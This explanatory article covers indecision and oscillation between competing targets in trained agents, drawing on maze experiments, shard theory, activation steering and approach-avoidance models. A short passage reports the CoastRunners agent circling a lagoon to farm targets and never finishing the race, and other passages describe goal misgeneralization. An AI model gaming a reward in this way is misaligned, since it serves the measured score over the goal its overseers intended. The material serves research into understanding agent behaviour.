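# Indecision and oscillation between competing targets in trained agents

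## What counts as indecision in a trained agent?

A trained agent is indecisive when it hovers, turns back or loops among possible targets and reaches none of them, although it is able to reach at least one. Here, "agent" covers both reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, and language-model agents, which are text-generating models that act by issuing commands to a game, a browser or a computer.

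In a simple example, an agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, walks up to the crossbar and has to turn left or right. Throughout training, a red ball lies at the end of the left arm, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. After training, someone moves the ball to the end of the right arm. The agent could now plausibly head for the end of the left arm, where the reward has always been, or for the ball, which has always come with reward. It walks three steps to the left, turns round, passes the junction, walks three steps to the right and turns round again. It keeps doing this until the step limit ends the episode (one run of the task).

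The agent's *policy* is the rule, here usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. A *target* is any place, object, answer or plan the agent can pursue, and this maze has two. The junction is a *decision point*, a state where the routes to two targets split. *Commitment* means pursuing one target long enough to reach it or to find that it can't be reached. The changed maze is *off-distribution*, meaning that it differs systematically from what the agent encountered in training, where the ball was always in the left arm.

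Some agents also estimate, for each available action, the total future reward that follows from taking that action now. This estimate is the *action value*. Later reward counts for less in it, because a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 written $\gamma$, multiplies reward once for each step of delay:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

If an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ expects a reward of 1 at each end of the crossbar, six steps away, both ends are worth $0.95^6$, or about 0.74. After one step left, the left end is worth 0.77 and the right end 0.70. An agent that acted consistently on these values would keep going in whichever direction it first stepped, so turning back needs an explanation.

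The explanation depends partly on the agent's type of policy. A *deterministic* policy always gives the same action for the same observation. A *stochastic* policy gives each action a probability and draws one. If a deterministic policy has no memory and observes the whole maze from above, an agent that turns left at the junction once will turn left there every time. It may come back out of the left arm, but it will then turn left again, and it can repeat this forever without entering the right arm. To alternate between the arms, as the agent in the example does, a policy needs some randomness, some memory, or an observation that depends on where the agent has just been, such as the direction it faces.

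The T-shaped maze is a hypothetical example. The closest published experiment is in Brown and Young (2026). *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* trained agents to find an object of fixed colour and shape in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. Each training maze held one goal object, and agents received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young then put the trained agents in mazes with two objects, in combinations never rewarded during training, and ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

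The choices were fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent and fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. The scores then correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This is some evidence that agents do not simply flounder when faced with a choice they were not trained to make. It is weaker evidence about indecision, because the accuracy figure leaves out near-ties, where one would look for an agent that cannot settle. The "neither" outcome combines agents that hover between two objects, agents stuck against a wall and agents that ignore both objects. Ignoring both is common, since Brown and Young note that their agents typically do not pursue most objects. The "neither" episodes therefore give at most an upper bound on indecision.

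*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where the path to the gem ran through the line. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner, which the paper does not explain.

### Three forms, and how to measure them

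To get further, an observer has to look at the path as well as the outcome. Indecision takes three visible forms.

In the simplest form of indecision, the agent hovers at the decision point. It stands still, turns on the spot or pushes against a wall until the episode ends. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes an extreme version called paralysis, in which the program keeps evaluating its options and never takes a step. Howard studied a hand-built route planner on a small grid rather than a trained neural network, so his work doesn't show how often trained agents behave this way, but his descriptions and detectors are still useful.

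The agent in the T-shaped maze shows another form of indecision, reversing between targets. It makes real progress towards one, abandons it, then does the same with the other. *Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how this could happen in a game where a behaviour tree, a hand-written structure, selects which of several policies controls the agent at any moment. The policy for chasing a cow leads the agent too close to hostile creatures, so the tree switches to the policy for fighting them, then back to the cow, and so on without end. The paper presents this as a possible failure and does not report how often it happens.

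The remaining form is looping, in which the agent passes through the same few states repeatedly. Howard gives the example of a rule that always moves to the least feared neighbouring cell. Cell A has a fear value of 0.1, and its neighbours have 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the rule moves to the 0.3 cell, B. B's other neighbours both have 0.4, so the rule moves back to A. The agent alternates between A and B forever, even though the rule, which has no memory, works as designed at every step. A small penalty for undoing the last move breaks the cycle. Language-model agents can loop too. *AgentSpec* (2026) describes one in Minigrid, a set of simple grid worlds, that faced a wall, turned right to look for an opening and then kept exploring along the same row until it ran out of steps. A differently assembled agent avoided the loop and reached the goal, though somewhat inefficiently.

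A simple measure goes with each form.

A measure of reversing is the number of times in an episode that the agent switches from approaching one target to approaching the other. It is sensible to count a switch only if the agent holds the new heading for at least two steps, to exclude momentary wobbles.

Hovering can be measured by net progress per step, $(d_0 - d_T)/T$, where $d_0$ and $d_T$ are the shortest distances to a target at the start and end of the episode and $T$ is the number of steps. With two targets, the score is the higher of the two values. An agent that walks straight to a target scores 1.

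Looping can be measured as the share of steps that repeat an earlier state-and-action pair. If $T$ steps contain $U$ different pairs, this share is $1 - U/T$.

The table applies these to four made-up episodes in the T-shaped maze. Each episode starts at the junction, the arms are six cells long, and the step limit is 24.

| What the agent does | Reversals | Net progress per step | Share of repeats |
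|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to either end (6 steps) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pushes against the wall at the junction | 0 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Goes three steps out and back, in each arm by turns | 4 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Steps between the junction and the first cell on the left | 0 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

No single column is enough. Net progress identifies all three failures but does not distinguish between them, and it depends on when the episode ends. If the limit had been step 21, when the agent was three cells into the right arm, the reversing episode would have scored 0.14. Hovering and tight looping look nearly alike in the last column, and the border between them is a matter of convention. Howard flags paralysis when the program keeps planning without moving, and a loop when a cycle of two or three positions persists beyond a brief transient. The share of repeats also requires a sensible definition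 of "same state". In a game with moving enemies, the exact screen image may never recur, so the observer has to compare something coarser, such as the agent's position. Work on language-model agents uses its own recurrence rule.

The standard score for navigation does not do this job. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommends success weighted by path length, which is

$$S \cdot \frac{L}{\max(P, L)}$$

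where $S$ is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it fails, $L$ is the length of the shortest path and $P$ the length of the path the agent took. Every failed episode scores zero, whether the agent hovered, looped or marched briskly to the wrong place. Successful episodes can hide hesitation as well. As *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out, the score has no penalty for pausing or pivoting, since neither makes the path longer. An agent could dither on the spot for a hundred steps, then walk directly to the goal, and get full marks. This is why the measures above count steps and not distance.

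### Behaviour that only looks like indecision

A high share of repeats can also come from an agent that pursues a single goal well. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets laid out along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Google DeepMind (2020) notes that the reward for hitting targets had made circling the optimal policy. Such cases can be recognised by looking at the reward along with the path. In Brown and Young's maze, circling could only lose reward. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and their discount factor of 0.95, 200 steps of circling works out to a return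 of about −2.

A language model that keeps switching between two different answers is indecisive, because it has competing candidates and fails to settle on one. Repeating the same phrase or sentence word for word until it hits a length limit doesn't count as indecision, because no second option competes with the phrase and the text isn't progressing toward any target.

Training produces a third false alarm. Each update changes the agent's policy, so over many updates the agent may go left for a while, then right, then left again, though each version of the policy may be decisive. A single episode logged during training can even mix two versions. Brown and Young's agents, for example, collected 256 steps between updates, and since an episode could last up to 200 steps, an update could fall in the middle of one. Researchers can avoid both problems by freezing the policy before testing it,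 and the term indecision properly applies only to a frozen policy's behavior.

Switching targets for a good reason does not count as indecision either. Howard gives the example of a driver in the Czech Republic whose satellite navigation kept sending him back to a closed motorway. He repeated the same route several times because the map did not update, not because he was wavering. Similarly, an agent that turns back because it has just uncovered a serious hazard is responding to new information.

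Two other terms name failures that are related to indecision but distinct from it. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills off-distribution but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained on the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level runs competently past a coin placed elsewhere and on to the end. In *capability failure*, the skills themselves break down off-distribution, as when the same agent dies or gets stuck on the way. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in their slides with an agent whose observations are corrupted by a change in contrast.

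Indecision does not fit neatly under either capability failure or goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for goal misgeneralization, based on whether a path looks goal-directed at all, but their tally for CoinRun has only the two kinds of failure. An agent that ran back and forth between the coin and the end of the level until time ran out would presumably be counted under "gets stuck", even though it might be able to reach either one without trouble if the other were absent. Whether the problem lies in its skills or its targets depends on the cause. There are four possible causes, and more than one may be at work in the same agent.

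*Competing influences* are two or more learned tendencies in one policy that favour different targets in the same state, so that the pulls towards the left arm and the ball cancel out or alternate. A *value tie* occurs when the action values for left and right are so close that small errors or noise decide which ranks higher. *Control failure* occurs when the agent cannot carry out a choice, whatever its targets, because it lacks the necessary memory, perception, planning or stable control. *Useful delay* is waiting or doubling back that serves a purpose, such as gathering information before an irreversible move.

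## Do trained agents carry more than one internal target?

Competing influences can explain indecision only if a single policy can contain them. Researchers disagree about whether training produces policies like that.

Shard theory, an account of how reinforcement learning shapes what an agent pursues, holds that trained agents will have several goals, each active in particular contexts. It calls a learned influence on decisions a *shard* if the influence is strong in some situations and weak in others. Alex Turner, one of the theory's main proponents, listed its claims in the comments under a blog post by Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. He also wrote that an observer can predict which goal will be active by asking which previously rewarded situations the present one resembles, and that each goal consists of smaller circuits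 that researchers can alter separately. In the T-shaped maze, the agent would have one shard for the ball and another for the left arm. Both favoured the same route throughout training, so they never competed.

Alternatively, the agent may have a single goal that training defined only for the situations it covered. For example, "go to the ball on the left" is a clear rule as long as the ball is on the left. If someone moves the ball, the rule no longer clearly applies, and the agent's behavior depends on how its network happens to extrapolate.

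Behaviour alone rarely shows whether an agent has more than one internal target or a single ill-defined rule, because either can send it to different places in different mazes. It is more informative to check whether the network contains parts that push towards each target, and whether changing one part leaves the other unaffected.

### The maze and the cheese

Most of the evidence comes from one maze-solving network, which Langosco and colleagues trained and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent is a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and looks for cheese. At each step it receives a small image of the whole maze and gives a probability to each of five actions (the four moves and doing nothing). It has no memory. The mazes fit in a 25-by-25 grid and have no loops, so there is exactly one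 shortest path between any two squares.

In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region. Reaching the cheese brought a reward of 10 and ended the episode. After 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, the agent found the cheese almost every time. In testing, the cheese could be anywhere, and the same policy went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others. In one maze shown in the blog post, the agent heads for the corner when it is three tiles from the cheese.

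Mini and colleagues tested whether these choices followed a pattern. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept those with a *decision square*, where the agent must choose between the cheese and the corner. They also dropped mazes with the cheese in the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 episodes.

They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted features of a maze into a probability, to predict whether the agent would get the cheese. Three features together gave 82.4% accuracy on mazes that the fit had not used:

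- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner,
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese,
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to take the cheese when any of these distances was larger. Removing the distance from cheese to corner lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than a percentage point. In one maze from the blog post, the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

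The last feature on the list, visual distance to the cheese, matters most to shard theory. The discount factor gives an agent a reason to care how many steps away the cheese is, but no reason to care how close it looks through a wall. Turner had predicted before the project that visual closeness would have its own effect, because seeing the cheese nearby would activate the cheese shard. The evidence for this is thin. Visual distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese are strongly correlated (0.886), and a commenter on the blog post warned that correlated features can produce misleading signs. Mini and colleagues responded by repeating the fit on many subsets of the data and features, and reported that the signs of all three features held. But in their own tables, the coefficient for visual distance is +0.523 in a fit with six features and −0.516 in the fit with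 three. Across 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the coefficient was zero in three and positive in one. They say they are more cautious about this feature than about the number of steps.

That leaves the distance from cheese to corner as the solid result, and it fits both readings. When the cheese is near the corner, the maze looks more like the training mazes, where a single vaguely specified goal would also work as intended.

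The regression is also limited as evidence about indecision, because "no cheese", like Brown and Young's "neither", could include other outcomes besides hovering. Mini and colleagues note that in some mazes the policy goes to neither the cheese nor the corner.

### One vague goal or several?

Turner argues that no simple single goal fits both the training and the tests. An agent that sought only the top-right region would not have earned full reward in training, because it would still have had to find the cheese once it got there. An agent that sought only the cheese would have earned full reward, but it would also have gone to the cheese in testing. He concludes that the network learned several goals, and that not all of them maximise reward on their own. By contrast, a single goal was enough for the network trained with the cheese always in the corner square. It learned to go to the corner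 and did not pursue cheese far from it.

This argument is partly aimed at the view that training picks whichever goal earns the most reward and that everything else about the network only breaks ties. One commenter doubted that anyone holds that view. The argument also doesn't rule out a compound rule such as "head up and to the right, and take the cheese if it is close," which fits the training and most of the tests. Whether that rule counts as one goal or two is partly a question of wording, but indecision depends on whether its two halves can push the agent in opposite directions from the same square.

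A later analysis of the same network looked for where the pushes toward the cheese and the corner combine. It examined the last convolutional layer, where the network has processed the image but not yet chosen a move. The layer is made up of *channels*, each a grid of numbers called *activations*. In one channel, the activations tended to have a high total when the path to the cheese led up. With the cheese in the training region, up was almost always the correct move when the total exceeded 30, and the agent went up. With the cheese elsewhere, the total was often just as high when only the path to the corner led up, and the agent still went up about 95% of the time. Setting this channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

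This result fits the single-goal reading quite well, because a signal for "the cheese is up" has become unreliable outside the training region. The analyst proposed something closer to competition, though. Many such channels each add to the score for a particular move, sometimes because of the route to the cheese and sometimes because of the route to the corner, and the final layers sum these contributions, so the move with the larger total wins. If that is right, the competition is between moves, such as up and right, and the network need not represent "cheese" and "corner" as alternatives.

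### Changing the target from inside

Mini and colleagues looked for a representation of the cheese at an earlier point, about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, or 32,768 activations in total. They picked out eleven channels by eye that had high values at the cheese's position. The high values moved with the cheese.

To test whether these channels matter for the choice, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze and let the network finish its computation. If the channels only carry the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the activations came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when they came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The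 channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, along with a little other information.

They also edited activations directly. Setting a single activation in one channel to +5.5 often drew the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, they used the shortest path to the chosen square and took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the moves along it:

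$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$. On 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These figures are per step. An agent that makes each move with probability 0.647 completes a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3% of the time, although it may still arrive by another route. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking parts that the team did not find. It was hardest to steer the agent towards squares far from the route to the corner.

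The most direct evidence for separate influences comes from another kind of edit. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations at the starting square with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations at every step made the agent mostly ignore the cheese. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. They built a second vector for the top-right corner in a similar way, and adding it made the agent more likely to go there. Subtracting the first vector while adding the second produced both effects.

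However, each vector worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector did not reduce corner-seeking. A vector that controlled the strength of a goal should work in both directions. A better explanation for the cheese vector is that subtracting it hides the cheese from the agent. The edited agent often behaved just as it did in the same maze without the cheese, and the vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two tiles of the original position. Adding the vector would then do little, since the agent can already see the cheese.

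### Does a channel encode a wish or a location?

The same doubt applies to the eleven channels. A commenter asked Turner and colleagues why they described one channel as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the agent's representation of its location, but not the strength of its motivation to seek it.

The team replied that different channels seem to encourage pursuit of the cheese under slightly different conditions, so they do more than represent a location. Turner also argued that a motivation has to consist of parts that are not themselves motivations. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation draws the agent towards a location that tracks the cheese, including a channel that supplies that location. The commenter accepted this but doubted that changing an agent's beliefs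 would give reliable control over one that makes complicated plans, and Turner agreed.

The dispute matters less for studying indecision than for controlling agents, because a channel that encodes only the cheese's location can still push the agent away from the corner if the rest of the network acts on it. But the objection does weaken the claim that the network contains two goals of the same kind. Eleven channels track the cheese, a visible object, while the agent also has a general drift to the top right, and nobody has found a matching set of channels for the corner.

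The edits also push the network outside its normal range. The cheese-tracking channel normally reaches about 0.6 at the position of the cheese, and the edit set it to roughly nine times that. The agent's response shows that the network can follow such a signal, but not that it chooses this way without the edit. The borrowed activations are better evidence because the network produced them itself. Edits can also break a policy. When the team added random numbers about as large as those in the cheese vector, the agent became somewhat incoherent, so indecision in an edited agent may come from the edit.

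### Where the cheese stops mattering

A follow-up on the same network used a 15-by-15 maze with no walls or cheese. The mouse clearly preferred the top-right corner only when it was near an edge or corner. In the middle, its movements looked arbitrary.

Adding cheese changed the agent's behaviour near the cheese and hardly anywhere else. Its effect on the network's activations also shrank with distance, fading markedly once the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal from cheese in the bottom-left corner. But simple classifiers trained on the activations of nearly every layer could detect whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the mouse stood. So the network represents distant cheese even though that cheese hardly affects the agent's behaviour.

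This matters for indecision because an agent can wander for two different reasons. At a junction where the cheese and the corner both exert a strong pull, it might waver because the pulls conflict. In the middle of an empty maze, there may be little or no pull. A mouse that picks directions at random there needs about 50 steps to get seven squares from where it started, so its path would look like hovering even without competing targets. An empty maze is also very unlike the training mazes, which always had walls. The follow-up did not establish why the agent moves as it does in the middle.

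The cheese influences the mouse only within a limited distance, which may help explain why this agent usually settles on a target. If the pull of the cheese grows as the mouse approaches, each step towards it makes another more likely. Whether an agent hovers between competing influences depends on how the pull of each changes as the agent moves.

### An agent with a list of targets

The maze agent had only one rewarded object. A later experiment used Heist, a game in which the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open locks and reach a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers instead of the maze agent's 15, until it finished the game almost perfectly.

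They then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one item in each arm. It could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in about 93% of trials. This looks like a habit carried over from training, where the blue key always came first.

The researchers could redirect the agent just by adding the same number to every activation in one layer. In one of the later convolutional layers, an offset of +4.8 made the agent take the green key first in 94% of trials, and an offset of −5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. In an earlier layer, an offset of only +0.30 sent it to the red key in 75% of trials. Steering the agent to the gem was harder. The best edit, in the first layer, worked in 50% of trials.

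The researchers propose that strongly negative activations mark the regions that the agent still has to visit. As it collects each item, the activations around that item rise towards zero. In one episode, the average for one channel rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 near the end. On this account, a positive offset makes the network's state resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone, so the agent goes for the green one. The researchers acknowledge that it is less clear why a negative offset leads to the red key. They also set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, which redirected the agent to the remaining arm in every trial. This is a more natural test than the large offsets because zero is within the normal range of activations.

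The Heist agent can therefore pursue several targets with one policy, but it doesn't appear to weigh them against one another at each step. It works through them in a fixed order, and the edit changes its place in that order. Mini and colleagues found particular channels devoted to the cheese in the maze agent, whereas the Heist network used the same channels for all four items and distinguished them by the level of activation.

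At extreme offsets, the agent more often collected nothing, although it still collected something fairly often. Indecision would show up in the trials where it collected nothing if the edit had made two targets equally attractive, but so would damage to the agent's ability to navigate. The researchers' summary does not break these trials down.

Both studies concern small image-processing networks trained on a single game, and the Heist results come mostly from one saved version of one network. Discussing the maze results, a sceptic predicted that a stronger learner would look more like a pure cheese-finder, and offered even odds that Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment, would get the cheese more than 90% of the time. Turner said that he would be somewhat surprised by that. He pointed out that a network with a quarter as many channels per layer had also mastered the training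 mazes, so the original was not too weak for the task. An agent trained with the cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 region still sometimes went to the corner. Neither Turner nor the sceptic reported running the Dreamer experiment.

### Has anyone seen these agents hover?

The maze studies and the discussions around them report no agent that hovers at a decision square or goes back and forth between the cheese and the corner. The agents mostly choose one target and go there. Evidence that a policy contains competing influences therefore does not yet show that the competition makes the agent dither.

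The analysis of the last convolutional layer mentions that the mouse very rarely gets stuck in an unexpected part of the maze, but doesn't describe what it does there. Mini and colleagues describe a maze in which the mouse stops short of the top-right corner and settles towards the bottom right. It goes all the way to the corner when the corner vector is added, so the corner was reachable. The team first dismissed such cases as exceptions but later took them as a sign that the mouse's goals are richer than "cheese" and "corner". The mouse may have a third target, or it may have stopped where the pulls towards its targets cancel out.

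The team's diagrams could help tell these apart. An arrow on each square of the maze shows which way the policy tends to move from there. If an agent were trapped hovering between two neighbouring squares, their arrows would point at each other. If the policy steps from each square to the other with probability 0.9, the agent makes about ten moves on average before it does anything else, and at 0.99 it makes about a hundred. None of the written descriptions of these diagrams mentions such a pair.

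The arrows can also hide a conflict between targets. The horizontal part of each arrow is the probability of moving right minus the probability of moving left, and the vertical part is up minus down. As Turner and colleagues acknowledge, an arrow of length zero is ambiguous. The policy might choose left and right with probability 0.5 each, which could be such a conflict, but it might also move aimlessly by choosing all four directions equally, or always stand still. Distinguishing these cases requires the five separate action probabilities.

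## When do two targets stop an agent instead of making it choose?

An agent can still choose between two targets that pull on it equally hard. An observer can work out when this happens without knowing anything about the network that produces the pulls.

An agent is in a straight corridor with a target at each end. Its position is $x$, which increases to the right, and $f(x)$ is the net push at $x$, which is positive if the agent tends to move right and negative if it tends to move left. Where $f(x) = 0$, the pushes cancel and the agent is at a *balance point*. If $f$ rises through zero there, the push is positive just to the right and negative just to the left, so a slight slip in either direction carries the agent further away, and it heads for one of the targets. If $f$ falls through zero instead, the push is negative on the right and positive on the left, so it brings the agent back after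 a slight slip, and the agent hovers near the balance point.

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with targets at −6 and 6, and each target pulls with a strength of one divided by its distance from the agent. The pulls balance in the middle, where both are 1/6. At $x = 1$ the right target pulls with 1/5 and the left with 1/7, so the agent keeps moving right. If each pull instead equals the distance, so that it weakens as the agent gets closer, the pulls still balance in the middle. But at $x = 1$ the right target now pulls with 5 and the left with 7, so the agent returns to the middle.

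With discounting, a target pulls harder as the agent gets closer to it. In the T-shaped maze with $\gamma = 0.95$, moving from six squares away to five adds 0.039 to a target's value, while moving from two squares away to one adds 0.048. The agent should therefore leave the junction, as the maze-solving mouse usually does.

An agent can still take many steps to leave a balance point of this kind. Near the point, the push is roughly proportional to the displacement, say $kx$, so an agent that moves smoothly needs $\ln(D/\delta)/k$ steps to get from a displacement of $\delta$ to one of $D$. With $k = 0.1$, an agent that starts a tenth of a square off centre needs 23 steps to get one square away, and one that starts a hundredth of a square off needs 46. In a short recording, either would appear to hover.

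### Approach and avoidance

Psychologists worked out much of this geometry for people and animals. Kurt Lewin, in *Field Theory in Social Science* (1951), defines a conflict as a situation in which forces of about equal strength act on a person in opposite directions. The person may be between two attractive things, between two repellent things, or facing one thing that both attracts and repels. His monograph *The conceptual representation and the measurement of psychological forces* distinguishes stable equilibria from labile ones, which a small push upsets.

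Two attractive targets usually produce a choice, for the reason given above, but two repellent targets can hold an agent between them, though only if walls keep it from leaving. If an adult threatens to punish a child unless the child does a disagreeable task, each repulsion grows as the child gets closer to its source, so $f$ falls through zero and the child is held in the middle. Lewin points out that the child then has a reason to leave, by running away or avoiding the issue, and that the threat only works if something blocks the way out.

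A single target can also stop an agent if it repels as well as attracts. Lewin describes a three-year-old trying to seize a toy swan from the waves at the seashore. The swan's attraction weakens slowly with distance and the waves' repulsion weakens quickly, so the child approaches when far from the water and retreats when close to it. Children may waver around the point where the two forces are equal until circumstances change or they make a decision.

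The American psychologist Neal Miller saw the same thing in rats. Coons (2014) recounts in *Neal E. Miller* that Miller trained hungry rats to run down a short alley for food and then gave them an electric shock at the goal. On later trials they tended to run part of the way and stop, and they stopped further from the goal if the shock had been stronger. In 1944 Miller drew on Lewin's analysis to explain this with two curves, or gradients, one for approach and one for avoidance. Both rise towards the goal, but avoidance rises more steeply, and the animal stops where they cross.

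As a made-up example, suppose approach has strength $5 - 0.5d$ and avoidance has strength $8 - 2d$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal in steps. Approach is stronger at three steps (3.5 to 2), avoidance is stronger at one step (6 to 4.5), and the two are equal at two steps. A stronger shock that raises avoidance to $11 - 2d$ moves that point out to four steps, as with the rats. If the rat is hungrier instead, and approach rises to $6.5 - 0.5d$, the point moves in to one step, where avoidance is 6 rather than 4. The rat gets closer but is more afraid when it stops, which Coons calls a seeming paradox.

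The cases can also combine when two targets each attract and repel the agent. *Stimulus-Response Conflict Tasks and Their Use in Clinical Psychology* describes this as Lewin's double approach-avoidance conflict. With the original curves and a target at each end of a 12-step corridor, avoidance reaches only four steps from each target and has no effect in the middle. An agent in the middle moves toward one target and stops two steps short of it. In a six-step corridor, avoidance of both targets reaches the middle, and the agent hovers between them.

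An observer cannot infer the strength of the push in these models from speed. Lewin reports that rats ran faster as they neared a goal, but that nursery-school children pulling a marble towards themselves showed no consistent change of speed. Both slowed markedly just before the goal. For an agent that moves one square per step, the strength of a push shows only in how likely each move is.

Hovering around a point also doesn't prove that two tendencies are in conflict. Fitch and Kvam (2026), in *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives*, note that crossing gradients often make a person oscillate around the preferred distance or settle at it. In the ship-piloting game they studied, however, some players had to stay near another ship without hitting it. These players had a single objective, and keeping their distance was the right way to pursue it.

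### Pulls that fade as the agent gets closer

A target's pull can weaken for ordinary reasons as an agent approaches it. Lewin mentions a nine-month-old who reaches for two rattles, gets one and is then interested only in the other. If getting close to a target reduces its pull in the same way, the agent turns towards whichever target it has neglected.

Reverdy and Koditschek (2017), in *A Dynamical System for Prioritizing and Coordinating Motivations*, built a mathematical model of a robot with this property. They wanted a robot that would visit two places by turns, like a night watchman. Its goals are at −1 and 1. Two weights, $m_1$ and $m_2$, give its current motivation to go to each goal, and a remainder stands for being undecided. The velocity is the sum of the two pulls,

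$$\dot{x} = m_1(1 - x) + m_2(-1 - x)$$

so each pull shrinks to nothing at its own goal. With fixed weights the robot never arrives. If $m_1 = 0.6$ and $m_2 = 0.3$, it stops at $x = 0.33$, a third of the way from the middle to the preferred goal, and with equal weights it stops in the middle.

The weights have to change for the robot to reach a goal. Reverdy and Koditschek made each goal more urgent when the robot is far from it and less urgent when the robot is near, with some delay. Urgency feeds into equations borrowed from research on how honeybee swarms choose a nest site. Bees committed to one site physically interfere with bees committed to another to make them give up. Similarly, the robot's motivation for one goal suppresses its motivation for the other.

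If urgency has a weak effect on motivation, the robot settles midway between the goals with equal weights on both, a state that Reverdy and Koditschek call deadlock. If the effect is strong, the robot moves back and forth between the goals in a regular cycle. When urgency follows distance without delay, and with the suppression strength they used, cycling replaces deadlock once the gain, the number that scales urgency, reaches about 10.9. With a delay, cycling starts at a lower gain, and one simulation produced a cycle at a gain of 2.5.

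The swings start small and grow with the gain. A robot just past the threshold sways around the middle without getting near either goal, while one well past it patrols between them as intended. Changing the gain alone can therefore move the model from hovering to reversing. However, the model was not trained, and the mathematics covers only two identical goals in open space. The proof that a cycle exists when urgency is delayed also depends on a conjecture supported only by simulations.

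### When the values of separate goals add up to standing still

Some agents can fail to choose between two purely attractive targets with discounted rewards because of how they calculate value, although the corridor suggests that such targets should always lead to a choice.

In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues analysed agents made of several learners, called advisors. Each advisor learns action values for one part of the reward, such as a single piece of fruit. At every step a fixed rule adds up the advisors' values for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

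An advisor usually learns with the standard rule, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best next action. Here "best" means best for that advisor's own reward. Each advisor's estimate thus assumes that it will control the next move and every move after that. But the agent can only make one move at a time. For any next state $x'$,

$$\sum_j \max_a Q_j(x', a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_j Q_j(x', a)$$

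where $Q_j$ is the value learned by advisor $j$. The left side is the total that the advisors assume, and the right side is the most that any one action can be worth by their own estimates. The two are equal only if some action is best for every advisor. If the advisors disagree, the agent overestimates the state.

In the simplest case, an agent can stay put, take goal 1 or take goal 2. Each goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Each goal has its own advisor, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total value across the two advisors. Taking either goal is worth 1 to that goal's advisor and 0 to the other, so the total is 1. Staying is worth 0.9 to each advisor, because each advisor's estimate assumes the agent will take its goal on the next step, so the total is 1.8. The agent therefore stays, and because the values are the same on every step, it stays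 forever. With two equal rewards, this happens whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

Laroche and colleagues call a state an *attractor* if

$$\max_{a}\sum_j w_j Q_j(x, a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_j w_j \max_{a} Q_j(x, a)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight given to advisor $j$. The left side is the best total among the actions that lead somewhere, and the right side is what staying would be worth. As their proof makes clear, the actions on the left do not include staying. The definition also covers states where the agent has no way to stand still. An agent may wander through a whole set of such states, always moving but never choosing to finish any of its goals.

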